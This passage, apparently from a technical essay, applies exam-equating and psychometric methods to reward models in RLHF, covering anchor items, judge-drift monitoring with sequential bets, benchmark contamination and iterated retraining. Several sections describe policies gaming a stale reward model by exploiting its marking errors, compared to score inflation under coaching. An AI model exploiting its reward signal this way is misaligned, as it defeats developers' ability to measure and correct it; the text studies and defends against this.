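2. Some prompts, answers or labelled pairs keep their meaning over time.
3. Developers can keep these anchors out of training.
4. What holds on the anchors also holds for new answers.

If all four were true, a developer could detect drift and link reward scales much as an exam board does. The weakest step is inferring from the anchors to new answers.

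### Is a reward a measurement?

The shared formula is the best reason to think so, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* accordingly describes reward learning as fitting a latent utility model. *From Approximation to Emergence* counters that the Bradley-Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, and that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the Rasch tradition also requires the data to fit the model, and treats a poor fit as a sign of a problem with the items, the raters or the concept. Reward model training does not require the data to fit in this way.

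A poor fit is likely when one score combines several qualities. Most reward models give a single number, although ArmoRM, one of the models tested in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), predicts 19 separate attributes. Suppose answer A rates 3 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, while answer B rates 2 and 3. A reward model that weights accuracy at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2 scores them 2.6 and 2.2. If its successor weights the two qualities equally, the scores are 2.0 and 2.5. As with a model judge whose weights change, no conversion of the old scores can match the new ones.

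Sachdeva and Boudol compared a hate-speech scale built from human ratings with one built from language models' ratings, using one survey question to align them. The two scales ranked comments similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, so a single shift could not align both ends. Agreement among the models also did not guarantee a sound scale, since they agreed well about violence even though the steps between its response categories were out of order.

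The objection doesn't rule out linking, which requires only that converted score differences predict the right preference rates. A developer can test this separately for code, medical advice and other kinds of prompt, and link scores only where the predictions hold. If a reward model scores several attributes, linking each one separately would avoid the problem of changing weights.

### Do anchors keep their meaning?

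A frozen answer's text can't change, and judges will probably still prefer a plainly better answer next year. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that we need evidence that labels measure a preference before we combine them. It found that when the same person rated nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of pairs. In another dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were, and 17% of their ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

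This noise is not symmetric, according to the paper, because less consistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). Some defenders of current practice argue that a richer statistical model could absorb the noise, but a model that treats inconsistency as random error would miss this pattern.

A better way to choose anchors is to retest them. Developers can show judges the same pair again later, reword it and swap the order of the answers, then keep only pairs with stable verdicts. This needs only a small set of repeated items, but it favours clear-cut cases, so the anchors may miss a change in how people judge subtle or value-laden answers. Retesting also can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Detecting that requires comparing groups of annotators, for instance with methods for differential item functioning.

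Even a stable preference may be a poor guide to what helps people. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) tests helpfulness more directly by having people or models solve questions with one of two plans. The more helpful plan is the one that makes the question easier, as measured by solvers' accuracy and speed, adjusted for their skill. This is a good use of item response theory because the evidence doesn't depend on preference labels.

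### Quality or presentation?

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still prefer elaborate answers for no good reason. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons alone can't reveal this. They model the judge's preference for answer $a$ over answer $b$ as

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa\big),$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, $c$ is the judge's taste for elaboration, and $\kappa$ is a preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add any number $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract it from $c$. Every predicted preference stays the same.

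Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 73% of the time, averaged over both orders, which corresponds to a difference of about 1 in log-odds. If $c$ is the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, the elaborate answer may be better by 1 with $c=0$, equally good with $c=1$, or worse by 1 with $c=2$. Xu and colleagues found that 48 sets of real verdicts contained no information about how to split such a difference between quality and bias, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. Position bias is easier to detect, by swapping the answers.

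One solution is to write the same content in both styles and have the judge compare the two versions. Their quality cancels, which leaves $c$, the judge's preference for elaboration. This preference counts as bias only if the elaboration adds nothing for the reader. Xu and colleagues ensured this by using phrases with no content.

The other solution is to correct for elaboration only when the corrected scores agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule allowed no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, but the trials used so few separate datasets that the true rate could be as high as 6%. The check matters because length is sometimes a real sign of quality. On one set of news summaries, the method found 52% of the best summaries without a length correction and 43% with one. For five cheap judges that wrongly favored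 elaboration, a correction raised the equivalent share by 20 to 32 points, while stronger judges such as GPT-5.1 needed no correction.

A reward model trained on a biased judge's labels learns the apparent quality, $\theta+cx$. Anchors labelled by the same judge can't reveal the error, because a constant bias produces no drift.

### Can developers keep anchors out of training?

A developer can keep anchors private more easily than an exam board can, because thousands of students see the exam board's anchors and may remember them. On public benchmarks, leaked questions can inflate a model's score. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) treats a leaked question as a broken anchor and compares a model's accuracy on the original wording with its accuracy on a paraphrase. After adjusting for any change in difficulty, models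 deliberately trained on the test questions scored 19 percentage points higher on the original wording, while models trained only on legitimate material scored about 1 point lower.

Among 47 public models from 2024 or earlier, rankings based on the original and paraphrased questions were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997). This supports using the scores to rank models, but it is weaker evidence that they measure progress. A leak could raise every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking correct but make the apparent progress since the previous year false.

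Paraphrases also failed to expose models that had trained on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng detected these models with newly written questions, on which accuracy was 33 points lower. A developer therefore needs a supply of new anchors as well as a locked store of old ones.

### What old anchors cannot detect

Exam boards routinely draw conclusions about a whole test from its anchor questions, which works when the anchors resemble the rest of the test, but a policy's newest answers may not resemble any anchor. The method in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) has a mild version of this problem. Its reusable anchor questions give poor estimates of a model's ability when the model falls outside the range of the models used for calibration, so the method generates new questions near that model's limit.

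A frozen reward model is the decisive case. It is a fixed function, so it will give an old answer the same score in ten years as it does today. Every anchor's displacement is exactly zero, however badly the model misjudges new answers. (The robust z is zero divided by zero.)

Relabeling the anchors doesn't solve the problem. The reward model in the earlier example learned from short answers that longer is better. Current judges still prefer the longer ones among those answers, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the anchors. But among the much longer answers that the policy now writes, judges prefer the shorter ones, and the model still predicts the opposite. Finding this error requires a fresh probe, which is a small set of labels for the new answers.

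| | The frozen reward model scores them | Current judges compare them |
|---|---|---|
| Old anchor answers | The scores never change | Shows whether the judges have changed |
| The current policy's answers | The scores may be wrong | Shows whether the reward model still predicts the judges (a fresh probe) |

A fresh probe can show that the predictions fail, but not whether the cause is a stale reward model or a change in the judges. Having judges relabel old anchors helps to distinguish the two. If they give the same verdicts as before, a stale reward model is more likely but not certain, because the judges may have changed their minds only about features that no anchor has, such as great length.

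Reusing old prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the current policy's answers to them are still new, and the reward model's scores for those answers are as doubtful as any others.

Old anchors do show when a judge has been replaced. Sunkavalli calculated that having the old and new versions of a model judge score the same 20 essays would detect four of his five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. The fourth premise therefore holds only in a narrower form, that results on old anchors apply to answers similar to those anchors.

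### An examinee trained on its own score

Secret anchors also can't stop a policy from learning which responses the reward model scores highly. Schools face a similar problem when their funding or reputation depends on exam results. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) calls the result score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than students' knowledge of the subject does.

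Apart from cheating, they describe two ways this happens. The first, which they call reallocation, is that teachers may move time from untested topics to tested ones. Students get better at the tested topics, but their scores no longer represent the whole subject. The second is that teachers may coach students to exploit unimportant details of the test. For example, a preparation book for a Massachusetts exam pointed out that questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, and advised students to use triangles with sides in the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13.

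Koretz and Béguin define the effective weight of a skill $\pi_i$ in a test score $\zeta$ as

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\partial\zeta}{\partial\pi_i},$$

the amount by which the score rises when that skill improves slightly. Inflation becomes possible when these weights differ from the importance people attach to each skill. Suppose people care equally about an answer's completeness and correctness, but a reward model weights them at 0.8 and 0.2. A policy that gains 1 point in completeness and loses 1.2 in correctness raises its reward by 0.56, while quality falls by 0.1.

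Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on human scoring rubrics: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics followed this pattern. Its answers became more complete but less correct, which closely resembles reallocation.

Training a policy against a reward model differs from coaching a student for an exam in two ways. First, a teacher has to guess from past papers what next year's exam will reward, whereas a policy receives the reward model's score on every practice answer and can find errors that no one anticipated. Second, a coached student usually gives an answer that is correct by the marking scheme, whereas a policy can raise its reward with an answer that the reward model marks wrongly. Making the questions less predictable would help against coaching but not against a policy that exploits marking errors.

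*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) endorses earlier work showing that validity evidence from low-stakes testing can't justify using a test to hold schools accountable. By the same reasoning, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark before training is weak evidence of its accuracy after weeks of optimising a policy against it.

Koretz and Béguin propose adding audit items to the live exam. Some would cover topics the exam usually neglects, and others would ask about familiar topics in an unfamiliar style. If students improve on the ordinary items but not on the audit items, their scores are probably inflated. Students may not take a separate audit test seriously, and mixing the items into the live exam avoids this problem. The problem doesn't arise with a policy, provided the audit prompts look like ordinary ones.

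Coaching students on the anchor questions can distort the scale. Suppose students improve by 0.2 logits and coaching makes the anchors another 0.3 logits easier. The board concludes that students improved by 0.5 logits and overestimates the difficulty of every new question by 0.3. Audit items added at this stage have the same error, so the board can't use them to measure inflation that occurred before they were added.

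Koretz and Béguin suggest including audit items from the first year, before coaching starts. Alternatively, students in a district where the exam doesn't count could take both the anchors and the audit items. This is a burden for schools, but a developer can do it easily by keeping a copy of the policy from before reward training, which can answer old and new prompts at any time. A separate judge has to assess those answers, because the reward model's scores are in doubt.

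Evaluators can compare differences even without a common scale. Koretz and Béguin recount a study of whether, on Kentucky's exams, schools with large gains did relatively worse on new questions than on reused ones. They did, modestly, in three of four mathematics comparisons, but not in reading. A developer could similarly check whether new labels contradict the reward model most often on the kinds of prompt where reward has risen fastest.

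These audit designs were proposals without field results. Koretz and Béguin also warned that schools and officials benefit from larger gains, which an audit can only reduce or leave unchanged. They thought an independent party might have to run the audit. The same conflict of interest arises when the team training a policy also reports its progress.

### Too few examinees

Exam boards estimate the difficulty of a question from hundreds or thousands of students, but a developer may have only a handful of reward models. In the Rasch model, $N$ examinees who each have an even chance of success give an item's difficulty a standard error of

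$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\times0.25}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt N}.$$

With four reward models, the error is one logit. Reducing it to 0.15 would take about 180 models. Models trained on mostly the same labels also tend to make the same mistakes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models would.

The shortage already affects benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) selected the 25 most discriminating prompts from two sets of harmful requests. On other data, these prompts kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination. Constraining the analysis with assumptions about plausible values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

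Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the link between two versions of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. Only seven systems had results on both versions. The estimated slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. With seven shared systems, researchers can reliably detect only slope errors of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% error would take about 31 shared systems.

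Developers can get more information from each examinee by using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that probabilities give more precise item estimates, and a reward model supplies a probability for every pair. It also helps to estimate the average difficulty of a large batch of pairs instead of the difficulty of each pair.

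The same language models can answer every question in a benchmark, which is rarely feasible with students. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this to link different parts of the benchmark through the models that answered all of them.

### What is practice and what is proposal

Researchers already use testing methods widely when language models are the examinees. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a curve for each benchmark to put models' scores on one ability scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses as anchors the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages, then tests the rest for differential item functioning. Many-facet models of human and model raters are also used, though mostly in research.

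The closest trial to equating a reward model is Sunkavalli's work with model judges of essays. Simple linear equating, which matches the mean and spread of human scores, left a typical error of 154 points out of 1,000, slightly better than the 160 left by correcting the mean alone. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution did worse, at 178, because it overfitted the 100 anchor essays. At a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

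No published work appears to equate successive reward models. *VerifyBench* (2025) notes that reward scales vary considerably between models, and that benchmarks therefore test whether a model ranks pairs correctly. The nearest work is *CHARM* (2025), which uses Chatbot Arena scores to find which policies a reward model overrates or underrates relative to GPT-4o-mini, then retrains the reward model on preference data corrected for the mismatch. The retraining improved all five reward models tested on standard benchmarks, while training on uncorrected data helped little or not at all. But *CHARM* changes the reward model instead of converting its scores, and it doesn't link one generation to the next.

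Equating successive reward models and adding audit prompts to reward training are still proposals. Collecting the data for equating would be easier than for most exams. Two reward models can score the same million answers without the fatigue or practice effects that human test-takers show, so a developer could estimate the slope and intercept of the conversion between their scores very precisely. It would be much harder to establish that the two models measure the same thing, and a precise conversion would not show that they do.

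## Monitoring a live feedback process

Developers can use old anchors to detect changes in a judge and fresh probes to detect when a reward model is out of date. A developer who keeps training and releasing policies needs to run both checks continually. However, frequent checks produce false alarms, and a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the policy.

### Frozen anchors for a changing judge

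Many companies use a language model as a judge to score their product's answers, and call in engineers when the average score falls. The judge often runs on another company's servers, so its version may change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a system for determining whether the score fell because the product got worse or because the judge changed.

The main monitor tracks the quality of the product's answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger judge scores a sample. The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that quality on some topic has fallen by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

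A second monitor watches the strong judge. Before monitoring begins, the developer sets aside some answers with human scores, and neither the answers nor the scores ever change. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one of these anchors, chosen at random. If the judge gives anchor $a$ a score of $y(a)$ and people gave it $h(a)$, the gap statistic is

$$g=\frac{y(a)-h(a)+1}{2}.$$

A gap of 0.5 means the judge agrees with people, and a lower gap means it is harsher than they are. The judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start, because the monitor compares each new gap with $g_0$, the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. The average gap excludes the product's new answers, so it can change only if the judge does, even if the product gets worse.

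### Checking at any time

According to Li, the usual way to monitor a judge is to run a z-test on the most recent gaps whenever a new one arrives, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over 27 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 75%. Li's simulated streams allowed up to 240 tests each, though these overlapped and so weren't independent. The z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of 60 streams where the judge did change, the alarm came before the change.

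Li replaces the test with a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, it multiplies its wealth by

$$1+\lambda\,(g_0-g).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier gaps and is always small enough to keep wealth from going below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average $g_0$, so the expected multiplier is exactly 1, as in a fair game. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance that wealth *ever* reaches 100 to 1 in 100. The developer can therefore check after every anchor, for years if necessary, without raising the chance of a false alarm above that limit.

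For each of $R$ scoring criteria, Li runs two bets, one on harsher scoring and one on more lenient scoring. An alarm sounds when any bet's wealth reaches $2R/\alpha$, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below $\alpha$. With five criteria and $\alpha=0.1$, there are ten bets and the threshold is 100.

Suppose the judge becomes 0.15 harsher, which lowers the gap by 0.075. With $\lambda=1$ and no noise, wealth grows by 7.5% per anchor and passes 100 after 64 anchors. If the judge scores one anchor for every five product answers, the alarm comes after 320 product answers. A change half as large would take about twice as long to detect.

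### Which alarm comes first

Li's rule gives a verdict based on whether and when the two monitors fire. If neither fires, the verdict is "none". If the anchor monitor fires first, or within $W$ answers after the main monitor, the verdict is "judge". If the main monitor fires first and the anchor monitor does not fire within the next $W$ answers, the verdict is "system", meaning that the product has changed.

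The order matters because the same judge scores both the anchors and the product. If the judge becomes harsher, the product's scores fall too, and the main monitor may fire although the product is as good as before. If the anchor monitor is too slow, a developer following the rule will wrongly conclude that the product got worse. The developer can speed up the anchor monitor by using more anchors and scoring them more often. Making the main monitor more sensitive increases the risk of a wrong conclusion, because it reacts sooner to the harsher scores. A developer who spends more on the main monitor therefore has to spend more on anchors too.

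Li tested this on two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (assistants' answers) and TL;DR (summaries). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. In one test, the change was an artificial drop of 0.25 in the scores from the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 50 anchors and one scoring for every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and one scoring for every five items, it made this error in no streams on HelpSteer2 and five on TL;DR.

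The next table shows the results with 200 anchors for two more realistic changes. In one, Li replaced the judge with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the other, Li kept the original judge but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

| Change | Dataset | Streams | Verdict "judge" | Verdict "system" | Verdict "none" | Median delay (items) |
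|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | HelpSteer2 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 498 |
| New version | TL;DR | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 0 | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 205 |

(Li's text gives the last result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results contain 120 streams.)

The new version tests only detection. It was mostly more lenient than the old one, and the main monitor detects only falling scores, so the rule had little opportunity to attribute a problem to the product. Elsewhere Li reports a 97% detection rate on HelpSteer2, apparently not counting two of the 60 alarms, which came before the change.

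The rule did well with the stricter prompt, which is the real test of attribution. It did better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores more there, so the anchor monitor detected the change sooner. The results on HelpSteer2 depended on a wide window of $W=300$. With $W=50$, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 streams instead of 10. But with the wide window, the developer has to wait for another 300 items before concluding that the product is at fault.

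In half of the streams with a stricter prompt, the product had also become worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. The rule never reports both problems at once, so after a "judge" verdict the developer still has to check the product with a judge they trust. When only the product got worse, the system detected this in 41 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR, and wrongly gave a "judge" verdict in two streams on each dataset. The monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item.

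### What the design assumes

The human scores must remain the right standard. If people's standards rise and the developer updates the judge to match, the anchor monitor will fire even though the new judge is better. Li recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically.

Li also pools anchors from all topics. If a judge starts scoring only code 0.2 lower, and a tenth of the anchors concern code, the average score falls by only 0.02, which the monitor would probably take a very long time to detect.

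The guarantee against false alarms depends on an accurate baseline. Li replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores may vary between runs, in which case a baseline from a single run contains some error. That error makes the bets slightly unfair, and over a long enough period even a small error could set off a false alarm. Averaging several runs would reduce the error.

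Li tested the monitor on scores, so it also fires when a judge lowers every score by the same amount, which leaves preference labels unchanged. For preference labels, the anchors should be pairs of answers. If $h=1$ for every pair, and $y=1$ whenever the current judge agrees with the frozen human preference, the gap falls only when verdicts change.

### Why the probe needs new labels

For a fresh probe, labels on an older policy's answers are a poor substitute for new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a similar shortcut, measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them to correct its verdicts on another's.

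Suppose a judge recognises 80% of an old policy's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. With the new policy it recognises 90% of correct answers but only 60% of wrong ones, because the wrong ones are more convincing. If 70% of the new answers are correct, the judge accepts $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4=75\%$ of them. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives

$$\frac{0.75+0.80-1}{0.80+0.80-1}\approx 92\%,$$

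which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 75%.

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler scored judges by adding the share of correct answers they recognised as correct to the share of wrong answers they recognised as wrong, then subtracting 1. Guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

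A reward model's own confidence isn't a reliable warning sign either. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, translated English summaries into other languages and scored them with a reward model meant for English. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, and its calibration error rose from 14.5% to 20.0%. When they instead replaced, added or deleted random words, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, which caught up only when the text was badly garbled. The reward model was small and is now old, but the result matters because a developer would want to catch a shift while it is still mild.

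### How large a probe must be

Suppose a reward model used to agree with a share $p_0$ of labels, and the developer wants to know if its accuracy has fallen to $p_1$. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the fall, the number of labelled pairs is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

The first term in the numerator allows for chance variation if accuracy hasn't changed, and the second allows for it if accuracy has fallen. Starting from 72.5%, the formula gives these sizes, with the fall that Meta saw on static chats in the first row:

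| Accuracy now | Fall (points) | Labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 15.3 | about 80 |
| 62.5% | 10 | about 185 |
| 67.5% | 5 | about 715 |
| 69.5% | 3 | about 1,950 |

With 80 pairs, the developer would raise the alarm if the reward model agreed with 51 or fewer of the labels. A collapse like Meta's therefore takes very few labels to detect, and any team that trains policies regularly could check for one before each release. Small declines take many more labels to detect.

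These sizes treat the original 72.5% as exact. If the developer estimates it from an earlier probe of the same size, each probe needs about 160 pairs to detect the large fall and about 3,900 to detect the three-point one. The labels must also be independent. Five pairs from the same conversation provide less information than five from different conversations, so it is better to take one pair per conversation.

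Having three people label each pair can be worthwhile when labels are noisy. In the three-annotator experiment by Nie and colleagues, training improved accuracy by 1.2 points on single labels and by 4.1 points on unanimous pairs. By the formula above, detecting the 1.2-point gain takes about 15,000 labels, while detecting the 4.1-point gain takes about 1,070 unanimous pairs. Even three people choosing at random would agree on a quarter of pairs, so collecting that many unanimous pairs would take at most about 13,000 labels and probably far fewer. However, a probe made of unanimous pairs could miss errors on close calls, as could anchors chosen for their stable verdicts.

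### What to measure on the probe

The developer can track the shortfall, which is the average rate of agreement with the labels predicted from the reward model's score differences, minus the observed rate. This is a better measure than accuracy, which also falls when the policy's answers become more alike in quality.

Suppose agreement has dropped from 72% to 60%. If the reward model now predicts 60%, its predictions reflect how close the answers are, and there is no sign that it is out of date. If it still predicts 72%, agreement is 12 points lower than predicted, and training will push the policy too hard towards answers that people don't much prefer. This shortfall should be calculated separately for each kind of prompt, so that opposite errors don't cancel out.

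A developer who runs a 5% test on a new probe every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. Li's betting method avoids this. For a reward model that predicts 72.5% agreement on every pair, the monitor can start with a wealth of 1, multiply it by 0.79 whenever a label agrees with the reward model and by 1.56 whenever one doesn't, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If the prediction is right, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. If the true rate has dropped to 57.2%, wealth reaches 20 after about 60 labels on average, compared with the 80 labels in the fixed design.

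A specialist should check some of the disagreements before anyone retrains the reward model to match the labels, in case the judges have missed real differences.

### Why benchmark accuracy can mislead

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average, so the policy changes little if all the answers it is likely to write have nearly the same score. Testing each reward model once on a fixed benchmark would take much less work than monitoring it during training, but could miss this problem.

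They measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores of a policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

If all score differences shrink to a tenth of their size, the variance falls to a hundredth of its value, and this minimum time becomes about 4.6 times as long. Multiplying every score by ten would fix that, but it would not help much if the reward model separated poor answers clearly and gave nearly equal scores to the good ones that the policy now writes. A reward model that works well for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for its successor.

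Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They used another reward model as the true reward, and made a perfectly accurate variant of it by moving its scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
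|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The trained model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback was the worst of the three at ranking the policy's answers. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The exact figures mean little because they come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to have low variance.

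High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because policies trained on inaccurate rewards stop improving sooner and may get worse. The average of variance and accuracy predicted early gains best, with a correlation of 0.94. A developer should therefore track both the shortfall on the probe and the spread of scores among the current policy's answers, which can be measured without labels.

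Some errors also matter more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that an error usually does little harm if the answer still scores below the policy's average or if the policy hardly ever produces it. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. Accuracy measures that account for these differences usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly. On a fresh probe, it makes sense to separately count the bad answers that score above the policy's average, since training will make them more common.

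In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar mismatch in creative writing. They trained language model judges to imitate a larger judge, used the trained judges to train policies, and had the larger judge rate those policies. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed test than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

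The second finding is uncertain because the larger judge also answered directly, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as the direct judges. When another language model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from policies trained with direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated policy's stories began with the same line, an obvious fault that its high ratings concealed. The study is still good evidence that developers should try out a reward model in training before choosing it for its accuracy, and should read some of the resulting outputs.

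### Reading the alarms together

The proxy score is the average reward on a fixed set of prompts. Meta's limit on win rates guards against overoptimisation of such a score, but a fresh probe tests for it directly. The table applies when the reward model is frozen and current judges label both the anchor pairs and the probe. "Worse" means the shortfall on the probe has grown.

| Anchors | Fresh probe | Proxy score | Most likely explanation | What to do |
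|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Rising | The policy is improving by the judges' standard | Continue training |
| Steady | Steady | Flat | The policy has learned what this reward can teach, or its answers' scores are too close together | Check the spread of scores within each prompt |
| Steady | Steady | Falling | The policy has become worse | Look for a fault in recent training |
| Steady | Worse | Rising | The policy is exploiting a stale reward model | Stop training on this reward and label new answers |
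| Steady | Worse | Flat or falling | The reward model is stale, but the policy isn't yet exploiting it | Label new answers before training further |
| Changed | Steady | Any | The judges have changed in a way that doesn't affect the current answers | Find out what changed before combining old and new labels |
| Changed | Worse | Any | The judges have changed, and the reward model may also be stale | Have the previous judge or trusted people label the probe again |

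## Restoring the reward scale over successive models

A developer whose reward model is out of date can buy new labels, reweight the old ones, or train the reward model on its own scores. These methods differ greatly in cost, but the most important difference is whether they add new information about which answers people prefer.

| Repair | New information | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh labels | Judges' verdicts on the current policy's answers | Flaws that the judges miss |
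| Importance weighting | How likely the current policy is to write each old answer | Errors on answers unlike any labelled ones |
| Joint training of policy and reward model | The current policy's answers, without verdicts on them | Errors that the reward model makes confidently |
| Linking | How two reward models score the same answers | Errors in either model |

### What repeated retraining should achieve

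Gao and colleagues extended their formula for overoptimisation to a developer who splits training into $k$ rounds and retrains the reward model on fresh labels before each one. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances the policy moves add up. If each round covers a distance of $d/k$, the total gain in true quality is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

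Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gain from a single round of the same total length. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d_{\text{peak}}=k\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1},$$

which is $k$ times as far from the starting policy as before. The gain at the peak is also $k$ times as large. With $\alpha/\beta=3$, four rounds would move the peak from a distance of 7.4 to about 30. The improvement comes from repeating the early part of the curve, where the reward model is still accurate. Retraining doesn't recover the part of the loss that $\alpha$ captures, such as the cost of selecting answers for their noise. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds and called for experiments.

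### Four rounds in practice

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports such an experiment with small models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds added labels on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts.

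Retraining the reward model helped. The first round's policy had a true score below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the fourth round's policies stayed above zero at the same divergence. Training the reward model on all labels collected so far gave larger gains than using only the newest labels or an equal-sized sample from every round.

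Combining all the labels also gave the reward model more labels, 4,000 by the last round instead of 1,000, so part of its advantage may come from quantity. The version that used only the newest labels is better evidence that fresh labels help, because it avoided the first round's collapse with no more labels than the first round had.

Every round should add the same amount under the formula, but in the experiment the gains shrank, and most methods improved little after the third round. The experiment isn't a clean test of the formula, because the most successful method restarted the policy from the same point each round, so the distances didn't accumulate. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, as the formula assumes, the results were much worse. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in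 the third and fourth. They attribute this to the narrower range of answers that a policy writes after long training. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy produced steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

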